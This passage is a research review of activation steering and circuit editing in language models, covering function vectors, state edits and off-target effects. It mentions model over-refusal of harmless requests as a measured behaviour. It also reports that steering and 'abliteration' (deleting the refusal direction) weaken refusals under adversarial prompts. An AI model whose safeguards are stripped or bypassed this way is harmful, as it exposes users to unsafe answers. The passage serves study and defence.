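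For single types of mistake, the circuits contained 0.26 to 0.44% of the candidate rows in Qwen3-8B and 0.60 to 0.74% in Llama-3.1-8B. Just switching them off raised accuracy on the failed problems from 0–4% to 76–94% in Qwen, and from 1–36% to 92–95% in Llama. Liu and colleagues also ran the same optimisation on random sets of as many rows. Accuracy with these averaged at most 13.5%, against 90 to 95% for the real circuits on the same problems, so the choice of rows matters.

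It is less clear that these rows contain a general reasoning error. The accuracy figures cover each full set of problems, including the four-fifths meant for training. When the problems were reworded and the same rows switched off, the gain in Qwen averaged only 15 points, compared with 74 to 91 points on the original wording. In Llama it averaged 46 points. Part of each circuit seems to depend on how the problems were phrased, especially in Qwen.

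Mixed sets of mistakes needed larger circuits of 1.40 to 1.49% of the rows. Retraining those rows raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, from 80% to 91%, slightly above the 88% from an ordinary low-rank update. Llama's accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, whereas the low-rank update cut it to 50%. Accuracy on the failed medical questions rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81% in Llama, but accuracy on the full medical benchmark rose by only one point in Qwen and not at all in Llama. The method seems to have corrected particular medical answers without making the models better at medicine.

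Repairs can also interfere with one another. When Liu and colleagues repaired five types of mistake in sequence, no earlier repair lost more than 8 points. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, studied what determines such interference. They used patterns in propositional logic, such as "A implies B and B implies C, so A implies C", which can appear in problems on any subject, including medicine. They estimated a circuit for each pattern in Qwen2.5-3B using attribution patching, and measured the distance between circuits in three ways. They then trained the model on one pattern and recorded how much its accuracy on the others changed.

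The more two circuits overlapped, the more an edit to one pattern affected the other. This resembles the ROME example, except that there the overlap was between inputs. Lei and colleagues call this relationship the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to overlap, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They found negative correlations between circuit distance and interference, mostly in one small model on short logic problems, and their measure counts improvements on another pattern as interference, as well as losses.

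They also tried to use the relationship in an editing method, REdit, which first trains the model so that different examples of the same pattern use similar circuits and different patterns use separate ones. It then applies an ordinary low-rank edit. On the easiest problems, accuracy on new examples of the edited pattern was 74.1% with REdit, 63.8% with the same kind of edit without this training, and 67.8% with ROME. Accuracy on other patterns was 94.3%, 84.9% and 89.8%, respectively. REdit's advantage shrank on the hardest problems, where ROME preserved other patterns as well as REdit did.

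After reshaping, the circuits for different patterns were further apart and edits interfered less. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the overlap themselves. But REdit also includes two safeguards that limit changes to existing behaviour, and removing either one lowered accuracy on other patterns in the easiest set from 94.3% to about 90%. About half of REdit's advantage over the plain low-rank edit therefore depended on having both safeguards and cannot be attributed to separating the circuits alone.

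## When steering works, does the model compute from a changed state?

Suppose a language model is given a report of a football match in which the home team leads 2–1. A researcher edits an activation, and the model now gives the score as 1–1. The edit may have changed the score the model uses in later computation, or it may only have made the answer "1–1" more likely. The researcher can test this by adding another home goal to the report. The model should then output 2–1 if it is computing from the edited score, and either 1–1 again or the true score, 3–1, if the edit only made "1–1" more likely.

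Anyone who relies on steering has reason to care whether it changes the state the model computes from or only pushes the model toward an answer. Only a changed state should be expected to have the right effects at every later step, including steps nobody has tested.

### Editing a state with a known update rule

Shih, Winnicki and Darve, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on a task with exact rules. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The task has eight possible states and two versions of the rules. One version follows the multiplication of quaternions (±1, ±i, ±j and ±k), where i × j = k but j × i = −k. The letter depends only on which moves have occurred, but the sign, called the "hidden bit", also depends on their order, so the model has to track the sequence to get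 the sign right. The other version uses the symmetries of a square, which also have a hidden bit but update it differently.

The edit takes place at the token where the model has just written the hidden bit. It changes the activation at layer 12 to stand for the opposite bit and leaves the written text alone:

x + P(mean activation for the edited state − mean activation for the current state)

This is the subtraction behind a steering vector, except that P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen dimensions out of 3,584. If the edit changes k to −k, the next state should change as follows:

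| Next move | Next state from k | Next state from −k |
|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| j | i | −i |

An edit that simply pushed the model toward "minus" would give the right sign after move j and the wrong one after move i.

After an edit to 16 chosen dimensions of the activation, the model's next hidden bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. Edits of the same rank in random dimensions, or in dimensions outside the chosen 16, succeeded in about 2% of cases. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than editing the 16 dimensions.

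Two controls checked that the edit supplied a state rather than an answer. In the move-swap control, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the square version. In the conflicting-continuation control, they inserted an activation from a real run in which the same state had led to the opposite next bit. If the activation had carried that answer, the model should have repeated it, but it followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases.

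The same edit had no such effect on the original model or on a version trained to give only final answers. A classifier could read the hidden bit perfectly from that token in all three models, because the bit is the token itself. A value can therefore be easy to read from an activation even when later layers don't use it as the task requires. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement. It was weaker when Qwen wrote all the states itself. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited state in 72% of quaternion runs and 85% of square runs.

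Shih and colleagues also looked for the connections that carry the edited bit to the next step. In the quaternion version, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect, and restoring it brought the effect back. In the square version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a fixed set of four connections accounted for 69% on average. The bit was stored compactly in both versions, in one direction for the quaternion version and two for the square version. Finding a compact value therefore doesn't establish that a single component reads it, even if one does in a similar task.

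This model's training required it to write down a state, which made that state convenient to edit. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence of a similar state in Claude models without such training. The method finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary by averaging, over many contexts, how a small change in a middle-layer activation affects the chance of producing that token now or later. Researchers can then swap an activation's readings along two of these directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Anthropic concludes that many later computations read from this shared set of directions. Suppressing the set leaves the model's writing fluent but makes the model worse at complex internal reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside reviewer whom Anthropic invited, finds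 the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. Some edits therefore probably change values that a model later uses, but this evidence doesn't establish whether ordinary steering vectors do the same.

### Function vectors and the model's own activations

A function vector is a steering vector that makes a model carry out a task, such as translation, without correct examples in the prompt. Shih and colleagues make these vectors using a method introduced by Todd and colleagues. For English-to-Spanish translation, they write prompts with ten correct word pairs, and shuffled versions that pair the same words wrongly, such as "dog" with "gato". They find the attention heads whose outputs from the correct prompts do most to restore the right answer when inserted as the model processes the shuffled prompts. They then average those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts to make the vector.

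Function vectors work well on many simple tasks. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested a simpler kind on 12 tasks in six models, using the difference in mean activations between prompts with correct and incorrect examples. With the best layer and strength for each task, steered models gave the right plural 85 to 100% of the time and the right past tense 82 to 98%. They did much worse at spelling words backwards (3 to 39%). Vectors made with one wording of a task usually worked with other wordings. The vectors were most effective on tasks the models could already partly do without examples, so they seem to activate existing abilities rather than add new ones.

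On the quaternion task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, not far below the 80% for the 16-dimensional edit. But only 6 to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in those 16 dimensions, so the two edits changed mostly different parts of the activation. This comparison can't rule out that later layers turned the vector's effect into a change to the stored bit.

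Shih and colleagues then tested whether function vectors recreate the activation a model naturally has on a correct prompt. If so, transplanting that activation into a run on the shuffled prompt should produce the right answer, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two runs. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing verbs to the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English to Spanish, with 64 new prompts each. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with its correct-prompt counterpart at the chosen layer and every later layer, which gave the right answer every time. The table shows how much each single-layer change raised the model's preference for the right answer, as a percentage of the reference.

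| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Natural change, enlarged to the same length | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural change, same length | 61.3% | 8.5% |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
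| Random direction, same length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The first two rows show that neither prediction held. At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so they don't put the activation at that layer where a correct prompt would have put it.

Llama's response depended on the vector's direction, since no other vector of equal length worked nearly as well as the right one. In Qwen, three other vectors worked at least as well, including one made for a different task. Random pushes had less effect, so Qwen did not respond equally to everything, but the success of its function vector is little evidence that its particular direction matters. It is unclear why the models differed, though Qwen's push was about three times larger relative to its natural changes, which may have contributed. The two tests also used different tasks,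 layers and strengths, so they don't show that Llama models are generally more selective than Qwen models.

The experiment was also limited to one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. They transplanted the activation only at the last token, so later layers could still use information about the wrong examples from earlier tokens. The model might keep its representation of the task at those earlier tokens or spread it over several layers. The result rules out a simple local account of function vectors, but it doesn't show that function vectors never change a state.

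In a further test, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly used the vector to form its own task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. In a second test, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The steering effect did not follow the assignment, and part of the effect stayed with the same literal label. This counts against the idea that the vector conveys a general instruction to give the correct answer.

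Nadaf applied each model's final output step to its intermediate activations to see what happens between the steered layer and the output. In Mistral, steering often made the right answer readable in these activations. In Llama and Gemma, it changed the readings very little, even when steering succeeded. The answer may have been present in a form that this method can't detect, but the contrast suggests that function vectors don't work the same way in every model.

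### Different vectors with the same effect

If many vectors produce the same behaviour, the behaviour can't reveal which one matches the model's own representation. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this applies to steering vectors. For a small push of strength α along v, the change in the logits is approximately

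change in logits ≈ αJv

where the matrix J records how each logit responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. If some other vector w has no effect on the logits, so that Jw = 0, then v + w has the same effect as v. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two entries, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) would be equivalent. Whenever such a w exists, there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

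The tests covered politeness, formality, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in one Llama and one Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector made little difference to how strongly classifiers rated the trait in the output. Vectors from two methods also had similar effects on the ratings, even though some pairs pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54 for sentiment in Llama.

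The experiments support the practical conclusion better than they support the theory. If the added directions had no effect on the output, the logits should have stayed the same. But in a test with directions of matched length, adding the perpendicular direction in Qwen moved the logits about as far as the original steering did (41 and 44 for formality). So the vectors received similar trait ratings but did not have the same effect on the model. Similar ratings are strong evidence only if the original vector changes the rating a lot. One would also normally expect vectors with a clearly negative cosine similarity to have opposing effects. The derivation covers only small pushes, for which the linear approximation is accurate.

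Other work also suggests that successful steering does not identify a unique direction. In 2024, jacob g w reported that one model could have several steering vectors with very similar effects. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features and found the matching concept feature among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Shortcomings of the SAE may partly explain this result, but it still suggests that naming a vector after the behaviour it produces is risky.

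A vector may also change one expression of a trait without changing the others. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while models answered questionnaires about taking risks or performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that affected the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that affected their behavior. If steering had changed a single underlying attitude to risk, both should have changed together.

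### One vector with several effects

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) takes its version of the hypothesis from Anthropic's Chris Olah. In that version, adding two concepts' directions represents both concepts together, and moving further along a direction represents more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present.

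Hewitt constructed a counterexample to each claim. He trained a single vector that, at each of four strengths, steers a model toward a different task and not the other three. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the earlier example, this would be like 3r making replies polite and 6r making them French. Someone who had tested only 3r would call r the politeness direction and would not expect 6r to produce French. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third one.

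Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, whereas a difference of means or an SAE direction comes from the model's own activations. A critic could object that his vectors are therefore less natural, but Hewitt sees no good reason to think so. He argues that averages of activations are odd too, and cites evidence that trained vectors steer better and do less damage. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

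The objection is still relevant despite Hewitt's reply. His vectors prove that a model can respond to one direction in very different ways, but not that this is common with ordinary steering vectors. However, the function vectors in the Qwen and Llama tests were tens of times larger than natural changes, and at that size it is hard to justify assuming that a direction keeps its usual meaning.

Substantial evidence supports the hypothesis. Nadaf's results show that adding vectors works for many behaviours. Linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, even the days of the week, which some models arrange in a ring. Xu and colleagues also measured a roughly linear response to moderate steering strengths, which fits the hypothesis. Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure and that some directions may be truly linear, but his examples undermine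 the stronger assumption that any direction has one meaning at every strength and in every combination. Anyone using a vector at a new strength, or together with another vector, therefore needs to test it under those conditions.

### How refusal steering reaches the output

Researchers can trace the components through which a vector acts even without knowing whether it changes a state. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for vectors that make models refuse more or less often. They used attribution patching at every token of the reply to compare steered and unsteered runs of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. About 8 to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect.

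In two of the models, they compared three ways of making the vector: a difference of means and two kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through circuits that overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice as large carried less than 10%. Quite different vectors can therefore have the same effect because they act through largely the same components, which makes non-identifiability more concrete.

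Steering could change a head's attention scores, which determine which tokens it copies from, or its values, which determine what it copies. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels throughout the reply reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.8%, while holding the values at theirs reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy.

Much of the vector's effect on the values is direct, and removing this direct part reduced steering by 47%. In each head, the direct contribution points in the same direction whatever the prompt, and in several heads that direction corresponds to words such as "forbidding" or "never". This looks more like a constant bias toward refusal than a state that the model reads and updates. But it is only part of the effect, since removing the vector's direct input to the MLPs reduced steering by a similar 45%, and Cheng and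 colleagues did not examine the MLPs in detail. Refusal also has no known update rule like the one for quaternions, so researchers can't run the same decisive test on it.

Most entries in a refusal vector are dispensable. The vectors kept most of their effect when the least influential 85% of entries were set to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. When all but 9 of the 3,072 entries in one Llama vector were set to zero, its effect on one test fell by only about 5%. When entries were chosen at random, only about 40% could be set to zero before the vectors lost much of their effect. The three kinds of vector also shared more of their important entries than chance would predict. Knowing that most entries are dispensable may help researchers make steering more selective. However, these results cover a single behaviour and one layer per model, and other kinds of steering may work differently.

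### Right answers by the wrong route

The methods for finding mechanisms have a similar problem, because they also insert altered activations and check the model's answer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods produce activations outside a model's natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the unusual activation can also trigger a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and that pathway may produce the expected answer, so that the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that played no part in the result.

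Researchers usually can't tell which pathway produced an answer, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and could be switched off to see which interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". They trained a direction so that swapping the activation's component along it between two prompts would also swap the pronoun. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81 and 100% of the successful swaps depended mostly on those pathways. Training a direction to produce an answer favors any pathway that works, including one the model would never otherwise use.

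On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying the successes that came through planted pathways. A better test holds later neurons within their normal range for a given answer and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

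In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions, so the problem may be uncommon there. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but only in a search that Liu and Chen deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The test can miss unusual combinations of normal values, so a low rate does not guarantee that an intervention worked through the model's usual mechanism.

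## What else changes when a model is steered?

A vector that makes a model more polite may also make it wordier, worse at arithmetic or easier to mislead. Readers will notice repetition and broken grammar in the output, but most off-target effects appear only when someone tests for them. Researchers have found that steering can affect general ability, behaviours close to the target, safeguards, and decisions that seem unrelated to it.

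### Fluency and general ability

Steering makes a model's output less fluent. The text becomes repetitive and its perplexity rises, meaning that a language model assigns it lower probability. Steering also moves activations away from those the model produces on ordinary text, and *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes the loss of fluency to this drift, which grows with steering strength and can build up from token to token.

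*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to clamp an SAE feature in which the next component receives the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The reconstruction is never exact, so using it could lower the model's ability even if the clamp changed nothing. Running the model on unclamped reconstructions as well would separate the effect of the reconstruction from that of the clamp.

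Also in 2024, Anthropic published a case study on reducing social biases by steering SAE features. Goyal and Daumé III cite it as evidence that this kind of steering can degrade a model's capabilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally alter others.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. An AI judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

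score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

A fluent reply full of references to the Golden Gate Bridge gets 1.5 if it only loosely addresses the question, and 0 if it ignores the question. The formula doesn't measure knowledge, mathematics or safety, so a vector could halve a model's maths score and still get full marks. Under the benchmark's instructions, example replies should also include the concept even where it makes the text less coherent, so it is hard to say which oddities in a steered reply are unwanted side effects.

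*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, based on tests of Gemma-2-9B with material from several Stack Exchange forums. It uses *AxBench*'s ratings, so it doesn't show how steering affects abilities those ratings don't cover.

Yang and colleagues measured many of those abilities when they tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Besides fluency and relevance, they tested language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. They also varied the strength of each adjustable method to see how side effects grew as the concept became more prominent.

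In both models, every activation method that made the concept appear more strongly than a purpose-written prompt did also had more side effects overall. For example, one trained method raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 points on a 0–2 scale, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Trained vectors generally did better than vectors computed by subtraction. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept usually still appeared, but replies became less fluent and less relevant.

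This is stronger evidence for prompting than *AxBench* provides, though it comes from one model family and mostly from interventions at a single layer. The comparison also depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, so a developer who cares only about mathematics might rank the methods differently. Steering also has an advantage over a fixed prompt, because its strength can be adjusted and can go beyond what the prompt achieves.

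*How Far Can You Steer?* measures how much steering can change a model's behaviour while keeping the loss of ability within a set limit. It covers seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and steers each behaviour both up and down, which makes 56 cases. For each case, it looks for the steering strength that changes the behaviour most without lowering the model's score by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three tests, which cover general knowledge, school science and everyday reasoning. It then fixes the settings and repeats the measurements on new questions.

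| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because a case passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the budget, and a 1-point margin leaves little room for sampling error.

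The budget limits losses only on the three tests it includes. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school maths problems, which were not among them, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The estimate for any single case is noisy because the maths test had only 64 questions, and 42 of the 56 cases were consistent with no change. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average and tended to rise more with stronger pushes (rank correlation 0.82).

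In free-form writing, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish its reply when steered against refusal or towards hallucination. Steering in either direction along the hallucination vector slightly raised the average hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0–4 scale, even though the vector had worked as intended in both directions on multiple-choice questions. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), search for the least disruptive change that still moves an activation a given distance towards the target.

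### Related behaviours

A model can keep its general abilities and still change in how it treats people or which opinions it favours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered for one of three targets (compliance with harmful requests, less hallucination or less social bias) and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes outside the target:

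entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

If three scores changed by +6, −6 and 0 points, the average change would be zero, but the entanglement would be 4.9. Entanglement counts improvements as much as losses, so it suits a test of specificity but is a poor measure of harm.

Reasoning barely changed, with entanglement below 2 points whatever the target. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviours, such as sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10 points in Llama and reached about 5 in the other two models. A developer who tested a steered model only on reasoning benchmarks would miss most of these changes.

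The direction of a side effect was often hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In one setting, reducing implicit bias in Qwen made its explicit bias worse. Steering models to comply with harmful requests made them more sycophantic, but the effect on their moral judgement ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

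By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that seem to call for it reduced the side effects further, except when the target was bias.

Siu and colleagues chose behaviours that matter for safety. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied a wider range of 67 behaviours, including empathy, the use of analogies and caution over harmful requests. They made a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They applied each vector at five strengths to up to 96 prompts, and an AI judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly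 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths that left the text intact. The largest was 1.09 points, in the smaller Gemma model, where steering towards clear explanations of policy also made the model take more initiative.

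A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made replies more elaborate or more terse, which raised or lowered initiative, depth of explanation and the use of examples together. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so it can't explain most of this. About half of the significant effects stayed much the same when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern from the data, so correcting for elaborateness would leave many side effects in place.

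These results depend heavily on the AI judge. A second judge from another model family gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their agreement with the judge met the standard set in advance for only four. The overall pattern is probably more reliable than the result for any single pair of behaviours.

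A test of the target behaviour can hide a side effect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. A score that recorded only how much the outputs changed could be the same in both cases. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more.

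### Safeguards under adversarial prompts

Many models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce this over-refusal, but Goyal and Daumé III found that it is not enough to check that the steered model still refuses harmful requests. They tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, making each vector from 256 examples. They measured general specificity, control specificity, which they tested with plain harmful requests, and robust specificity, for which they added adversarial prompts that try to get round the safeguards.

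The results for a difference-of-means vector in Llama-3.1-8B are typical:

| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | 84% | 92% |
| General knowledge | 55% | 48% |
| School maths | 45% | 50% |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 97% | 93% |
| Harmful requests with adversarial prompts handled safely | 55% | 27% |

The drops in general knowledge and ordinary safety were not statistically significant, but safety under adversarial prompts fell by half. Across all models and methods, the adversarial safety score dropped by 5 to 30 points. Some combinations of model and method also did worse on general knowledge or ordinary safety. For example, one trained vector lowered Qwen's general knowledge score by 29 points, and three methods significantly weakened ordinary refusals in the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

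Goyal and Daumé III tried to protect refusal by including harmful requests and refusals among the examples of good behaviour. Adversarial robustness fell by similar amounts with or without these examples. Another method removes much of the over-refusal direction's overlap with a direction for genuine refusal. It often reduced robustness less than the other methods did, but the losses still ranged from 9 to 25 points.

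Their explanation is based on a two-dimensional projection of the activations at one layer, where harmful requests with adversarial prompts lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then have much the same effect on disguised harmful ones. If this is right, a cleaner set of examples won't solve the problem, because the model doesn't separate the two kinds of request well at that layer. But the projection is suggestive evidence at best, because the requests could still be separated in the few thousand dimensions it leaves out.

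The steering vectors for trusting a supplied document had the same weakness. In Llama-3.1-8B, difference-of-means steering cut accuracy from 46% to 25% when the model was given a distracting document, but barely changed accuracy without a document. Since no safeguards were involved, this seems to be a general problem with testing for side effects only under familiar conditions.

Steering can also affect safety when the vector has a less obvious connection with refusal than over-refusal vectors do. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. With plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With simple adversarial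 prompts, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model.

They traced the differences to the vectors' overlap with each model's refusal direction. For one kind of adversarial prompt, cosine similarity with that direction explained 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. Vectors tended to make the model safer if they pointed along the refusal direction and less safe if they pointed against it. The vector most strongly aligned with the refusal direction also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

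Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector before steering. If that component caused the effects, removing it should have largely eliminated them, but they shrank by an average of only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts the effects much better than it explains them. They suggest that refusal occupies several directions, of which they removed only one, or that later layers restore the removed component.

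The overlap may not work as a predictor in other settings. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Both results may be right, because Ong and colleagues' prompts included borderline requests but not adversarial ones, and Li and colleagues had reported the kind of prompt with the clearest effect. But together the results give a developer little reason to treat low similarity as proof that a vector is safe. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that even random directions, or SAE features with harmless meanings, can weaken a model's safeguards.

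### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Some people delete the refusal direction from a model and publish the result as an "uncensored" version, assuming that nothing else changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this assumption on a task that gives a model nothing to refuse. It compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with published versions from which a third party had deleted the refusal direction. Each model used the same analysts' notes and debate to predict whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Each made five forecasts per company every week for 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 forecasts per model and 21,600 across the four models.

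The original models never refused, so every difference between the two versions is an off-target effect. The table gives the change after the deletion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that predict a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
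| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result, though the modified models were no better at forecasting. Fafuła had predicted an increase in optimism and registered that prediction in advance, and it held in both model families. Share prices mostly rose during those 18 weeks, but the modified models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen.

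Qwen became clearly more confident, while Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01. However, the share of Gemma's forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data, because almost no forecasts fell below the one he had registered. He also settled the list of uncertainty words only after the run, so the findings based on the cut-off and the word list both need a new test.

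General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the optimism. Every model always answered in the required format, and the two versions of Qwen scored the same on all other instruction-following checks. But the modified Gemma named a concrete price or level that would change its answer in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the unmodified version.

Fafuła also found that the modified Gemma had come with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. He discarded the affected forecasts and ran them again with the original template. Otherwise, he might have attributed the effects of a formatting error to the missing direction.

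The study doesn't include models with a different direction deleted, so we can't tell whether the refusal direction has a special connection with optimism or whether many deletions of similar size would have the same effect. The modified versions all came from one source, and the task used one language and one role. The study is still good evidence that the modified models differ from the originals in more than their refusals.

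### The size of the push, mixed directions and shared mechanisms

If the size of the disturbance causes a side effect, a random vector that disturbs the model equally should cause it too. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested the intended behaviours this way and found that its steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random and shuffled controls had almost no effect. But the paper does not report these controls for the losses in mathematics and fluency. The close relationship between steering strength and perplexity suggests that size causes most of the fluency loss. Running the controls on the mathematics and fluency tests would show whether size is responsible for those losses.

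Size seems to explain much less about the changes in style and manner that Ong and colleagues found. Random directions changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control was small, with one sample in each of six conditions, but a typical side effect was far larger, at 0.20 to 0.25 points.

It is less clear whether the effect on safeguards depends on the particular steering vector, because random directions can also weaken them. Goyal and Daumé III compared steered models with unsteered ones, so some of the lost robustness could come from disturbing the model at all. That explanation fits the results of Li and colleagues less well. Their vectors made models safer in some cases and less safe in others, and these changes correlated with the vectors' overlap with refusal. A general disturbance would probably not produce that pattern.

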